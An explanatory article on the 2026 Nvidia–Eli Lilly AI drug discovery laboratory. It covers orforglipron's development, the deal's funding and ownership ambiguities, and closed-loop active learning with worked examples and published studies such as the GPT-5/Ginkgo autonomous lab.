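# The Nvidia and Eli Lilly AI Drug Discovery Laboratory

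## How a drug is discovered and tested

On 12 January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced a joint laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Lilly's scientists and Nvidia's engineers would build AI models for drug discovery. The companies said they would invest up to $1 billion in it over five years (NVIDIA, 2026). To develop a drug, researchers pick something in the body for it to act on, find a molecule that does so, improve that molecule, and test it in animals and then in people. The models are mainly for the early part of this long process.

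Orforglipron, a weight-loss pill that Lilly has sold in the United States as Foundayo since April 2026, went through all of these steps, and the scientists who developed it published much of the early work. It is also an example of drug discovery without AI. According to the 2026 review *A Lineup for Next Anti-Obesity Medicines*, the molecule came from laboratory screening followed by traditional chemistry.

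### From a target to a pill

Drug discovery starts with choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. According to the 2019 modelling study *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, the target must play a causal role in the disease and be "druggable", meaning that some molecule can reach it and change what it does. The same study describes failure as most common for proteins that no drug has acted on before and for diseases whose causes are poorly understood, such as Alzheimer's. A bad choice of target can take years to show, because a drug may act on the protein as intended and still not help patients.

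Orforglipron's target, the GLP-1 receptor, carried little of that risk because injected drugs such as exenatide and semaglutide already worked by acting on it. The receptor is a protein on the surface of cells in the pancreas and elsewhere. It responds to GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that raises insulin and reduces appetite. The injected drugs are peptides, short chains of the same building blocks as proteins, and the digestive system breaks peptides down. The 2026 review *Orforglipron* explains that a small molecule can survive stomach acid and digestive enzymes. Such a molecule can go into an ordinary pill, but finding one that worked on the receptor was hard.

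A hit is a first compound that has some of the desired effect. *Structural basis for GLP-1 receptor activation by LY3502970* (Kawai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the search for the hit that led to orforglipron, then code-named LY3502970. The researchers exposed kidney cells carrying the human GLP-1 receptor to candidate compounds and watched for an enzyme that the cells produce when the receptor switches on. Most compounds in any such screen do nothing. Other groups had found small molecules that acted on this receptor, but those were too weak, or behaved too poorly in the body, to match the injected drugs. One hypothesis was that a small molecule could never touch enough of the receptor's pocket, which is shaped for a peptide.

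Chemists then turn the hit into a lead, a compound good enough to be worth developing. They change one part of the molecule, make the new version, measure it and repeat. Kawai and colleagues report "multiple cycles" of this, aimed at making the compound bind the receptor more tightly and giving it the properties a medicine needs. These aims often conflict, since a change that strengthens binding can make a molecule insoluble or very laborious to make, and chemists abandon many series of compounds at this stage. The group also froze the receptor with the drug attached and imaged it with an electron microscope, to a resolution of about 3.1 ångströms, roughly the length of two carbon–carbon bonds. The drug sat in the receptor in a way no other known compound did. In 2020 the group thought this position "would be difficult to computationally predict", but newer structure models have made that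 less certain.

A molecule that works on cells in a dish still has to reach the right place in a living body without causing harm. Whether it does depends on its absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which researchers abbreviate as ADMET. The share of an oral dose of orforglipron that reached the bloodstream was 33 to 43% in rats and 21 to 28% in monkeys, compared with at most 1% for semaglutide tablets in people. Candidates fail at this stage because the gut does not absorb them, the liver clears them too fast, or they are toxic.

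Animal tests can also mislead. Tests in ordinary mice could have made orforglipron look ineffective, because the drug has no effect on the mouse version of the receptor. Kawai and colleagues traced this to a single amino acid, which is tryptophan in primates and serine in mice. When they replaced the serine with tryptophan, the mouse receptor responded. They therefore ran their mouse experiments on animals carrying the human receptor, and in these the pill lowered blood sugar as effectively as injected exenatide. In monkeys, it raised insulin and reduced food intake.

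Human trials come in three phases. In phase 1, a small number of people take the drug so that researchers can see whether they tolerate it and how long it stays in the blood. Orforglipron had one such trial in healthy people and another, with rising doses, in people with type 2 diabetes, plus a separate study of whether food interferes with it, according to the review *Comparative Positioning of Orforglipron Among Selected GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Benchmarks*. In phase 2, researchers choose a dose and get their first good evidence of whether the drug works in patients. Mistaken ideas about the target often become apparent at this stage. *Pharmacologic Disruption*, a review of weight-loss treatments, reports that people on orforglipron lost between 9.4% and 14.7% of their body weight in 36 weeks, depending on the dose, compared with 2.3% on placebo, and that nausea and diarrhoea were the most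 common side effects.

Phase 3 repeats the comparison in far more people and for longer, which reveals rarer harms and benefits that earlier trials overstated. The larger of the two phase 3 obesity trials, ATTAIN-1, enrolled 3,127 people for 72 weeks. ChemXplore's *FDA approves Lilly's Foundayo (orforglipron), oral GLP‑1 for anytime dosing* reports that people on the highest dose lost 12.4% of their weight, compared with 0.9% on placebo. It also gives a smaller difference, 11.1% compared with 2.1%, for all treated participants. Both figures for the drug are below the best phase 2 group's result, even though ATTAIN-1 lasted twice as long, but the trials differed in their doses and participants.

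In the last step, a regulator decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated group of patients. The US Food and Drug Administration approved orforglipron, alongside diet and exercise, for adults with obesity and for overweight adults with at least one related condition. The approval came 50 days after filing and 294 days before the agency's deadline, according to the FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). An NME, or new molecular entity, is a drug whose active ingredient is new. The approval was fast because orforglipron was in a pilot scheme that gives selected drugs a faster review.

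Pfizer also developed danuglipron, a pill for the same receptor, but abandoned it during testing. Kawai and colleagues found that it depends on the same amino acid as orforglipron. Pfizer dropped a twice-daily version in late 2023 because most patients left a mid-stage trial over side effects such as nausea and vomiting, according to Reuters' *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron*. In April 2025 it dropped the once-daily version too, after one participant had a possible drug-induced liver injury, a problem that images of the receptor would not have shown. Pfizer (2025) said that the dose studies had met their main goals for how the drug moves through the body, and that more than 1,400 people had taken part in the programme.

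Danuglipron is fairly typical in this. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 sets of published figures on why drugs fail in human trials. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, a possible source of bias in their argument that animal tests predict badly, but the 77% comes from other people's counts. The 2026 review *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* attributes 40 to 50% of failures to lack of efficacy alone.

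### What models predict and what they learn from

The screening, the chemistry and the animal experiments on orforglipron were all wet lab work, which uses real cells, tissues and chemicals. Dry lab work is done on computers. For example, a chemist might score a million virtual compounds against the GLP-1 receptor and ask the wet lab to make the fifty with the best scores.

Most of that computation now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main seller of these chips. Lilly's own supercomputer has 1,016 GPUs and delivers over 9,000 petaflops, or about nine per GPU. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. AI figures like this usually assume low-precision numbers, which are accurate enough for training a model that scores compounds but not for many physics simulations, so they are not directly comparable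 with the ratings of traditional scientific supercomputers.

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. For example, they might train one to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences, after which it might need only a few hundred laboratory measurements to predict which variants of an antibody stay stable. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Boltz-2, which predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together and how tightly they bind. Drugmakers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own computers and retrain them on their own results without sending secret molecules to another company.

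An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with software or instruments. Given a weak hit, an agent could search the literature for related compounds, run a binding model on several thousand variants, and send the most promising to a robot for testing. Nvidia and Lilly use the term "agentic wet labs" for laboratories where agents plan or run some of the experiments.

No single model covers the whole path from target to trial. In an interview with Buntz (2026), in *Lilly’s Chief AI Officer on the NVIDIA alliance*, Lilly's AI chief, Thomas Fuchs, said that the industry needs dedicated models, and the article lists separate ones for most of the stages above. Typical uses look like this:

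| Stage | What a model can predict | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which proteins drive a disease | Patients' genetic data; changes in cells after scientists disable a gene or add a drug |
| Hit | The target's structure; whether and how tightly a compound binds | Published protein structures; results of earlier screens |
| Lead | The effect of changing part of a molecule; how easily chemists could synthesise it | Measurements on families of similar compounds; records of chemical reactions |
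| ADMET and animal tests | Absorption, time in the blood, likely toxicity | Earlier tests in cells and animals, many of them in company archives |
| Human trials | Which patients to enrol and where | Records of past trials; health records |

Predictions tend to get less dependable further down the table. Those of structure are the most dependable, because scientists have for decades deposited their results in a standard format in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Kawai and colleagues deposited their receptor there, where it can serve as another training example. No comparable archive exists for efficacy and toxicity in people. DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026) reports that Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, made much the same point on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, where he called finding a molecule that binds only a first step. Current models remain clearly limited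 in predicting whether the target matters in the disease and whether the drug will prove too toxic, which are the questions on which most drugs fail.

The shortage of data explains much of this. Language models learned from the enormous quantity of text that people had already written, in a form computers handle easily. "We have the whole internet to train on," Fuchs told Buntz. Biological data has to be measured, often in an animal or a patient. To learn how orforglipron moves through a rat, Kawai and colleagues dosed groups of four animals and drew blood eleven times over 24 hours, which gave them a handful of numbers about one molecule. Such numbers can also differ between species. The drug's half-life, the time its level in the blood takes to halve, was 10 to 12 hours in rats and 3 to 5 in monkeys. Orforglipron has no effect in ordinary mice, so a model trained only on data from them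 would have learned that the drug does nothing.

More computing power cannot fill the gap by testing every possible molecule. Fuchs said there are more possible drug-like small molecules than particles in the known universe. That is probably too high (a common estimate is 10^60 molecules, against some 10^80 particles), but 10^60 is still far too many to search, so a model has to make good predictions from what laboratories have measured. Ricks put human understanding of biology at 10 to 15% and thought it might have to pass 50% before AI could reliably predict complex biological systems. These are an executive's rough estimates, and it is unclear what they are percentages of. Both men conclude that automated laboratories should be built to produce biological data in bulk. Ricks added that public bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health might be better placed to pay for it.

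### The two companies

Lilly has the money to try because of one molecule, tirzepatide. This injected drug acts on the GLP-1 receptor and on the receptor for a second gut hormone, GIP. Lilly sells it as Mounjaro for diabetes and as Zepbound for weight loss. Revenue rose 39% to $24.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, driven mainly by those two brands, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Mounjaro brought in $10.7 billion and Zepbound $5.4 billion, together about two thirds of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Lilly Raises 2026 Revenue Outlook as Mounjaro, Zepbound Sales Rise* (2026). Foundayo, the pill, brought in $184 million. Lilly spent $13.3 billion on research and development in 2025, most of it unrelated to AI.

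Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, sells the GPUs used to train and run most AI models, along with the networking equipment and software that go with them. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice the figure of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Nvidia develops no medicines, and it gains whenever drugmakers decide they need more computing, whether or not their drugs succeed. In January, Nvidia and Eli Lilly named Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, as part of the joint laboratory's equipment. The chips had started shipping by the time Nvidia reported its October-quarter results.

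## What Nvidia and Lilly agreed to build

Nvidia and Lilly announced the joint laboratory at the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. Most of what is known about the agreement comes from their press release that day and from what their executives told reporters and the conference audience. The companies do not appear to have published the contract.

### The work and who does it

According to the release from Nvidia and Lilly, Lilly's specialists in biology and medicine will work at one site with Nvidia's engineers and model builders. They will first connect Lilly's automated wet labs with dry labs, so that experimental results improve the models and the models help choose the next experiments. The companies want this cycle to run day and night, with scientists taking part. They also plan to train new foundation models for biology and chemistry using BioNeMo, Nvidia's collection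 of models and software tools for those fields. They did not name a disease or target for the laboratory, or say how many drug candidates it should deliver, so outsiders have little basis for judging its progress.

At a press briefing, Kimberly Powell, Nvidia's vice president of healthcare, said Lilly would contribute drug research expertise and laboratory infrastructure, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Nvidia tag on partnership with new AI co-innovation lab, $1B investment* (2026). Nvidia would provide AI models, including open biology models and models that control robots, and capacity on DGX Cloud, its service for renting out AI computing. Powell also said the partners would keep creating "ground truth data in the lab", meaning measurements for training the models and checking their predictions. Fuchs and Ricks both see the shortage of such data as a main obstacle, so Lilly's laboratories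 matter at least as much to this plan as Nvidia's chips.

Fuchs described the division of work a little differently. He told Buntz that Nvidia brings people "used to building very large foundational frontier models", while Lilly brings "deep expertise in AI for discovery". (A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable of its kind.) By his account, Lilly already knows how to apply AI to drug research and mainly lacks experience training models at that scale. Lilly is also hiring for this work, advertising for an AI scientist at the laboratory to design, train and evaluate foundation models on the company's own experimental data, for $168,000 to $268,400 a year plus a bonus.

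The site is supposed to be in South San Francisco, a few dozen miles from Nvidia's headquarters and about 2,000 miles from Lilly's in Indianapolis. Fuchs's reason for having a site was that "there's nothing more powerful than sitting together". This is plausible, since model builders often do not know which measurements are unreliable and biologists often do not know what a model needs. But the advertised job is three days a week on site and two at home.

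The companies' plans beyond drug discovery are much vaguer. In the release they say they will "explore opportunities" to use AI in clinical trials, manufacturing and commercial operations, but they give details only for manufacturing. Lilly could build digital twins of its production lines, which are computer models detailed enough to show what a change would do before anyone makes it in the factory. It could also use robots to produce more of the medicines in high demand. Nvidia sells software and hardware for both. These uses have more to do with Lilly's factories and its supercomputer than with the South San Francisco site, although the release covers all of them together.

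The laboratory's role in clinical trials is less clear. Powell told reporters that the laboratory was "dedicated to" faster discovery and to AI models that improve clinical development, but the release says only that the companies will explore clinical development later. Trials take up much of the time and money in drug development, and a laboratory that works only on discovery would leave them mostly unchanged. The release is probably more reliable, since it sets out the order of work and Powell was summarising.

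The companies said the laboratory would also give expertise and computing resources to startups in Inception, Nvidia's support programme for young companies, and to biotech companies that use some of Lilly's models through its TuneLab platform. They did not say how much they would provide or on what terms.

### What Huang and Ricks said on stage

On the day of the announcement, Ricks discussed the laboratory at the conference with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Salian's *CEOs of NVIDIA and Lilly Share 'Blueprint for What Is Possible'*, Nvidia's own account of the conversation, quotes Ricks as saying that "each small molecule discovery is like a work of art." He wanted to turn this "artisanal" work into an engineering problem.

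The chemists behind orforglipron had to make and test each version of the molecule. Ricks thinks researchers can increasingly simulate huge numbers of molecules and discard most of them before making any. He thinks the next challenge is to use AI to find more drug targets. He called combining the two the "holy grail", because then "we can model the whole system at once".

Modeling the whole system would go well beyond the agreement. Nvidia and Lilly promised to connect experiments with models, which is difficult but mostly an engineering task. To model the whole system, they would also have to predict whether acting on a target helps patients, and current models are poor at that. Ricks's low estimate of how much biology people understand also suggests that this will be hard. His remarks at the conference are best read as a long-term hope, and five years may not be long enough to find out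 whether it is realistic.

Huang focused more on people, saying the laboratory would be large enough "to attract people who really want to do their life's work at that intersection" of drug discovery and computer science. Few people are expert in both, and technology companies compete for those who can train large models. An office near Nvidia that carries Nvidia's name may help Lilly a good deal with recruiting, regardless of what the laboratory produces. The two men also named diseases of the ageing brain, including Alzheimer's, as the next frontier for drug discovery, though these are among the hardest diseases to start with.

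### How much money, and whose

In the release, the companies said they would invest "up to $1 billion in talent, infrastructure and compute over five years". The $1 billion is a maximum, so they could meet this commitment by spending $300 million.

Some coverage missed this distinction. Fierce Biotech reported a commitment of "more than $1 billion", which presents the maximum as a minimum. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) credits the entire sum to Nvidia, although the article adds that Nvidia called it a joint investment "without elaborating on the financial terms". Lilly describes "up to $1 billion in combined investment" on its web page about the laboratory, and also uses "up to" in the job notice. The companies' written statements agree, so $1 billion is almost certainly the maximum for both companies combined.

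None of these statements includes the split between the two companies or explains how they value contributions in kind. Each company could be contributing half, or Lilly could be paying for nearly all the staff and laboratories while Nvidia supplies computing. The valuation method could change the total a great deal. If Nvidia provides cloud computing that it would normally sell for $200 million but that costs it $80 million to run, either number could count towards the billion. Lilly's contributions could also be valued in different ways if they include laboratories it already owns or data it collected years ago for other reasons.

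The money seems to be in addition to what Lilly is spending on LillyPod, its supercomputer in Indianapolis. Powell called the resources "dedicated" and "incremental", and Lilly describes the investment as building on the supercomputer it announced in October 2025. Buntz (2026), in *Lilly and NVIDIA unveil $1B co-innovation lab in South San Francisco*, places the supercomputer within Lilly's $50 billion programme of US manufacturing and research investment, but notes that Lilly did not separately disclose the machine's cost. Lilly's total spending on the two projects with Nvidia therefore cannot be calculated.

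The release is similarly ambiguous about the equipment. In the opening summary, the companies say that the laboratory's infrastructure "will be built on" BioNeMo and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Further down, they say only that the project "intends to harness investments" in future Nvidia designs, including Vera Rubin. Trade reporters mostly followed the summary. Kaylor, for instance, wrote in *Nvidia partners with Lilly to launch $1B AI drug discovery lab* that the laboratory would use the new chips. But Vera Rubin was still an upcoming product in January, so a laboratory that opened in March probably had to begin on older hardware, perhaps through DGX Cloud. The weaker wording fits that timing better. It also leaves open whether the laboratory will have its own machines or use ones that Lilly or Nvidia installs elsewhere.

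Although a billion dollars is a large sum for a research laboratory, it is small for these two companies. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to at most $200 million a year. If Lilly paid all of it, that would add about 1.5% to the $13.3 billion of research spending that Lilly (2026) reported for 2025. The percentage would be smaller if the comparison included the further $2.9 billion that Lilly recorded for acquiring experimental drugs from others.

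Lilly's research spending also rose by $2.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, more than twice the most the laboratory could cost the two companies combined over its five years. In the same results, Lilly lists the laboratory in a single line without terms, near entries for a $6 billion factory in Alabama and a $3 billion one in Europe. Nvidia took in more than $1 billion a day in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

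Even at the top of Lilly's advertised salary range, $200 million would cover about 745 AI scientists for a year, before bonuses, benefits, equipment and computing. With a few hundred staff and plenty of computing, the laboratory would be a serious research group by the standards of either industry. But the amount does not suggest that Lilly is staking its future on AI, because the company's finances would barely change if the laboratory produced nothing.

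Ownership of the results is arguably more important than funding, and the companies have said less about it. A model trained in the laboratory might combine Lilly's measurements, Nvidia's training methods and the work of employees from both firms. The release does not specify who would hold patents on a molecule identified with such a model, whether Nvidia could offer the model to other customers, or whether Nvidia would receive a royalty on any resulting drug. Nvidia publishes many of its biology models for anyone to download, which helps it sell chips, while Lilly's advantage depends partly on data that its competitors do not have. The companies have presumably settled these questions in their contract, perhaps by keeping models trained on Lilly's data private and publishing more general ones, but that is a guess.

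### Nvidia as partner and supplier

Nvidia is investing in the laboratory and also sells much of what it will need, so some of the investment could come back to Nvidia. The split between the companies is unknown, but as a hypothetical example, if each contributed $500 million and Lilly spent $200 million of its half on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would recover 40% of its contribution as sales. Such an arrangement would make the laboratory much cheaper for Nvidia than the headline suggests. Nvidia would also learn what drugmakers want from its next products and gain a prominent customer to show others.

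Nvidia has a reason to recommend more computing whether or not Lilly needs it. A drug discovery group short of good data might do better to buy laboratory robots, or to run the same experiment more carefully, than to train a larger model. With Nvidia's engineers present and BioNeMo as the agreed platform, the laboratory may favour the larger model. Lilly has some protection against this, because its own AI staff can judge what works and Powell herself stressed the need for new laboratory data. Nvidia would also gain little from a showcase that produced no useful science.

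Nvidia also works with Lilly's competitors. In the January article, Buntz lists earlier partnerships with Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Merck & Co. and Roche's subsidiary Genentech. The 2023 Genentech partnership is especially similar to the Lilly project. It uses Nvidia's cloud computing and BioNeMo for a "lab-in-a-loop", in which experimental data feeds directly into models that help choose targets and design molecules. Genentech is also based in South San Francisco. Nvidia and Lilly call their laboratory "first-of-its-kind", which can describe the shared site and joint budget, but hardly the scientific idea.

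Nvidia has made more deals since January. Pecci (2026) reports in *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry’s most-powerful supercomputer* that Roche expanded its collaboration with Nvidia in March and Bristol Myers Squibb did the same in July, each claiming some kind of computing record. Nvidia also courts smaller companies. At the conference where it announced the Lilly laboratory, Huang gave signed desktop AI computers to 13 people from 12 organisations that build models for drug discovery, including Isomorphic, Recursion and Insilico Medicine. Several of these organisations also design drugs.

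Lilly therefore cannot expect Nvidia's chips or standard software to keep it ahead for long, because its competitors can buy them too. Lilly's data and the daily attention of Nvidia's engineers are harder to buy. But those engineers will learn things at the laboratory, such as which kinds of measurement improve a toxicity model and which are a waste of money. Even if no data leaves Lilly, that knowledge could help Nvidia serve Roche or Bristol Myers Squibb. The companies have not said whether the engineers will work only for Lilly, or whether they must wait before joining a similar project elsewhere.

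Lilly warns in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, that AI partnerships and sharing AI technology with other companies may increase its competitive, legal and cybersecurity risks. The warning does not single out Nvidia, which may be a safer partner in this respect than most because it develops no medicines and would lose the drug industry's trust if it let one customer's secrets reach another.

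### What has happened since the announcement

In the release, the companies said they expected work to begin in South San Francisco "early this year", and Powell told reporters that the site should open by the end of March. Lilly's web page about the laboratory gave the opening date as 31 March. It is unclear whether the laboratory opened then or has opened since.

The statements from early 2026 all describe the laboratory as still to come. In a post about LillyPod that advertised Lilly's sessions at Nvidia's GTC conference in March, Nvidia called the laboratory "upcoming". Lilly wrote in its year in review that it had built its supercomputer and was "establishing" the laboratory. In May, Lilly's page about the laboratory still said that work "is expected to begin March 31". Companies often forget to update such pages, so this is weak evidence of a delay.

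Lilly's job notice for an AI scientist, still online in November 2026, is the most recent sign of activity. In it, Lilly says that the two companies "are launching" the laboratory. The notice is undated, and job sites often keep old advertisements for months, so Lilly may have written it in the weeks after the announcement, when "launching" would have been the natural word, or much later. It shows that Lilly set out to hire specialists for the laboratory, but not how many it has hired or whether they have started.

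The exact location is also uncertain. In January, Kaylor described the site as an "undisclosed location" in South San Francisco. Lilly's page puts it in San Francisco, which is a different city, and the job notice puts the laboratory in "the heart of Silicon Valley" and the job at "our Silicon Valley Hub". None of these descriptions includes an address, and people use the names loosely, so all three could refer to one building. Lilly could also have placed some staff closer to Nvidia's headquarters or changed its plans after January.

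In their statements, the companies also do not say how many people work at the laboratory, how many Nvidia employees are on site or how much money has been spent so far. They do not credit the laboratory with any model, dataset or drug candidate. The lack of announced results would not be surprising even if it had opened on time. Installing and testing automated equipment can take months, and a molecule that a model proposed in April would still need a good deal of chemistry and animal testing by the end of the year. A dataset or a model would be a more realistic first result, and the companies might well keep either private.

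The silence may have an ordinary explanation. At no more than $200 million a year, the laboratory is probably too small for securities rules to require Lilly to report on it separately, and both companies disclaimed any general duty to update their forecasts in the January release. The laboratory could also have started quietly, with a small group using existing offices and rented computing, long before its building was finished.

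## How models and laboratory experiments improve each other

Nvidia and Lilly call their planned cycle of experiments and model training a "continuous learning system". They have not explained how it will choose experiments. But Fierce Biotech reported that Powell described the aim as "closed-loop discovery", and researchers have published several examples of closed loops, also called lab-in-the-loop systems.

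In antibody projects that use machine learning, a model typically designs a large library of molecules and a laboratory screens it, according to *Protecting the data well* (2025), an account of Genentech's method by the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Researchers do not then feed the results back into the model, so it repeats its mistakes in the next project.

### The cycle as an algorithm

A closed loop starts with molecules that someone has already measured, perhaps a few hundred from an earlier screen, and repeats five steps:

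1. Train a model on every molecule measured so far.
2. For each untested candidate, predict its value and estimate how wrong the prediction might be.
3. Score the candidates with a rule that uses both numbers, and choose a batch.
4. Make the batch and test it.
5. Add the results, including the bad ones, to the training data and return to step 1.

The cycle ends when a molecule meets the project's requirements or the money runs out. Researchers call this approach active learning, because the model helps decide which data to collect. They usually call it Bayesian optimisation when the goal is to find the best candidate rather than to build an accurate model for its own sake.

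Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in step 2 by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. In *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (2025), McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, chemical engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used groups of five models in this way to predict properties such as toxicity. To choose experiments, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar molecules have similar values. Its uncertainty is small for molecules that closely resemble those already measured and grows as the resemblance decreases.

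One common rule for step 3 is the upper confidence bound:

score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

People choose k, which sets how much uncertainty about a candidate counts in its favor. When k is zero, the laboratory always makes the molecules with the best predictions.

Suppose chemists have five candidates and can afford to make two in the first round and one in the second. They measure potency on a scale where each extra point means the molecule works at a tenth of the concentration. Molecules A, B and C belong to a family they have tested many times. D and E share a ring that hardly appears in the training data. With k set to 2, the two rounds could go like this:

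| Molecule | Round 1 prediction | Score | Measured | Round 2 prediction | Score | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 ± 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.7 | | | |
| B | 6.8 ± 0.2 | 7.2 | | 6.56 ± 0.12 | 6.80 | |
| C | 6.6 ± 0.2 | 7.0 | | 6.36 ± 0.12 | 6.60 | |
| D | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 | | | |
| E | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 7.2 | | 6.48 ± 0.36 | 7.20 | 7.1 |

In the first round the chemists make A, because it has the best prediction, and D, which has the worst, mainly to learn about its family. Neither does especially well, but D scores one point above its prediction, which suggests that the model's prediction for E is also too low. If the model's errors on D and E have a correlation of 0.8, E's new prediction is 6.0 + 0.8 × (0.6 ÷ 1.0) × (6.6 − 5.6) = 6.48. Its uncertainty shrinks to 0.6 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.36. The same calculation lowers the predictions for B and C, because A scored below its own prediction.

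E now has the highest score, although B still has a slightly better prediction. The chemists make E and find that it is about two and a half times as potent as A. If they had always chosen the compound with the best prediction, they would have made A and B, then probably C, and never tried E.

D could just as easily have measured 4.5, in which case E's score would have dropped to about 6.2 and the chemists would have made B next. The selection also depends heavily on k. With k at 1, the chemists would have made A and B in the first round. No single value suits every project, because a high k uses up synthesis capacity on unusual compounds, while a low k keeps the laboratory working on familiar chemistry.

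Projects also have to balance several properties at once, and a laboratory cannot make every molecule a model might choose. The 2026 review *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery* recommends limiting the choice to molecules with a workable synthesis route, available reagents and assay capacity. Otherwise the algorithm may select isolated molecules that would be informative but take too long to make.

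### Published experiments

Genentech has published the closest precedent for Lilly's plan. Its lab-in-the-loop system came from Prescient Design, a startup founded in January 2021 that Genentech bought that August, according to *Machine Learning in Prescient Design's Lab-in-the-Loop Antibody Design*, a co-founder's summary of a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system starts with antibodies that already work, many of them from immunised animals, and improves them.

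Generative models first propose thousands of variants of a starting antibody. Other models predict how tightly each variant will bind its target, how well cells will produce it and whether it will stick to other things. The system then favours variants on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other variant matches or beats on every property. Researchers order DNA for the chosen variants, human kidney cells produce the antibodies, and an optical instrument measures how tightly they bind.

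*Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (Frey, Hötzel and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds on four targets, with more than 1,800 variants in total. Every target and ten starting antibodies yielded variants that bound 3 to 100 times more tightly.

The comparison with the starting antibodies shows that the process worked, but not how much the models contributed. Testing 1,800 variants chosen in almost any sensible way would probably have produced some improvement. To measure the models' contribution, Genentech would need to compare these results with those of antibody engineers given the same number of tests but no models.

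OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger loop, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, nutrients and lysate, the extracted contents of broken-up cells. The companies wanted a cheaper mixture for producing a green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

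GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, wrote the recipes. Software checked that Ginkgo's robots could carry them out, and the robots ran them in plates with 384 small wells. GPT-5 then received the results as a file and wrote the next set of recipes, with notes on its reasoning. It chose the new recipes by interpreting the data, whereas a Bayesian optimiser would calculate a score for every candidate.

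In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments in six months, covering 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The better-known figure of 36,000 mixtures, on more than 580 plates, is for the whole project. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

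GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this result. Smith and colleagues used Olsen's published results as the benchmark, so differences between the two laboratories could have affected the comparison. After the third round, staff changed the DNA and improved the preparation of the lysate. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper. Performance rose sharply in that round, but it is impossible to tell which change mattered most because staff made so many at once.

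Some of the saving also came from the protocol. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and Smith and colleagues' standard reaction used less of both, regardless of what else GPT-5 put in it. The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and the rest of the saving came from producing more protein per litre. GPT-5 probably helped most with increasing the yield, which was a real achievement with less lysate. It is unknown whether a conventional optimisation algorithm could have done as well with 36,000 tries.

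The MIT group's experiment is closer to the search for a pill. McDonald and colleagues looked for small molecules that block histone deacetylases, enzymes that help control which genes are active. Drugs that block these enzymes can treat some cancers, but most contain a chemical group that makes them hard to deliver and dose safely. The researchers excluded molecules with that chemical group from their search.

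The algorithm chose both the molecule and the kind of test. Docking, a computer estimate of how a molecule fits the enzyme, had a cost set at 0.01. A robotic test at a single concentration cost 0.2, and a full set of measurements at many concentrations, on a molecule made by hand, cost 1.0. For each option, the algorithm calculated the expected improvement, which is roughly the average amount by which a candidate might beat the best result so far, counting worse results as zero.

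In the first round, the algorithm chose 3,385 molecules for docking and 261 for robotic testing. The robots attempted 79 of those and made 40. In the second round they made 70 of 106, a higher share partly because the molecules needed fewer reaction steps. The algorithm also picked eight for the full test, and the chemists made five of them. The two rounds took a month and produced several new compounds that blocked the enzyme at concentrations below one micromolar. None matched trichostatin A, a natural product that blocks it at 1.8 nanomolar, but they could be starting points for further chemistry.

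McDonald and colleagues also tested their algorithm on existing data for five other proteins, which allowed a fair comparison with other methods. For one of them, complement factor D, it found the best molecules about 30% faster than the next best method. For another, it did worse than a conventional funnel, which tests many molecules cheaply and then retests the best ones. For a third, ordinary Bayesian optimisation was the most efficient. The algorithm worked best when the cheap tests were somewhat informative and the candidates were varied. A drugmaker may not know in advance whether its project meets those conditions.

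In a second small-molecule study, *Algorithm-driven, phenotype-directed bioactive molecular discovery*, Piticari, Griggs and colleagues (2026) directly checked whether their algorithm chose reactions well. They ran two rounds of 80 chemical reactions and looked for products that changed the appearance of human cells. For the second round, the algorithm chose half the reactions for their similarity to earlier successes and half to explore new chemistry.

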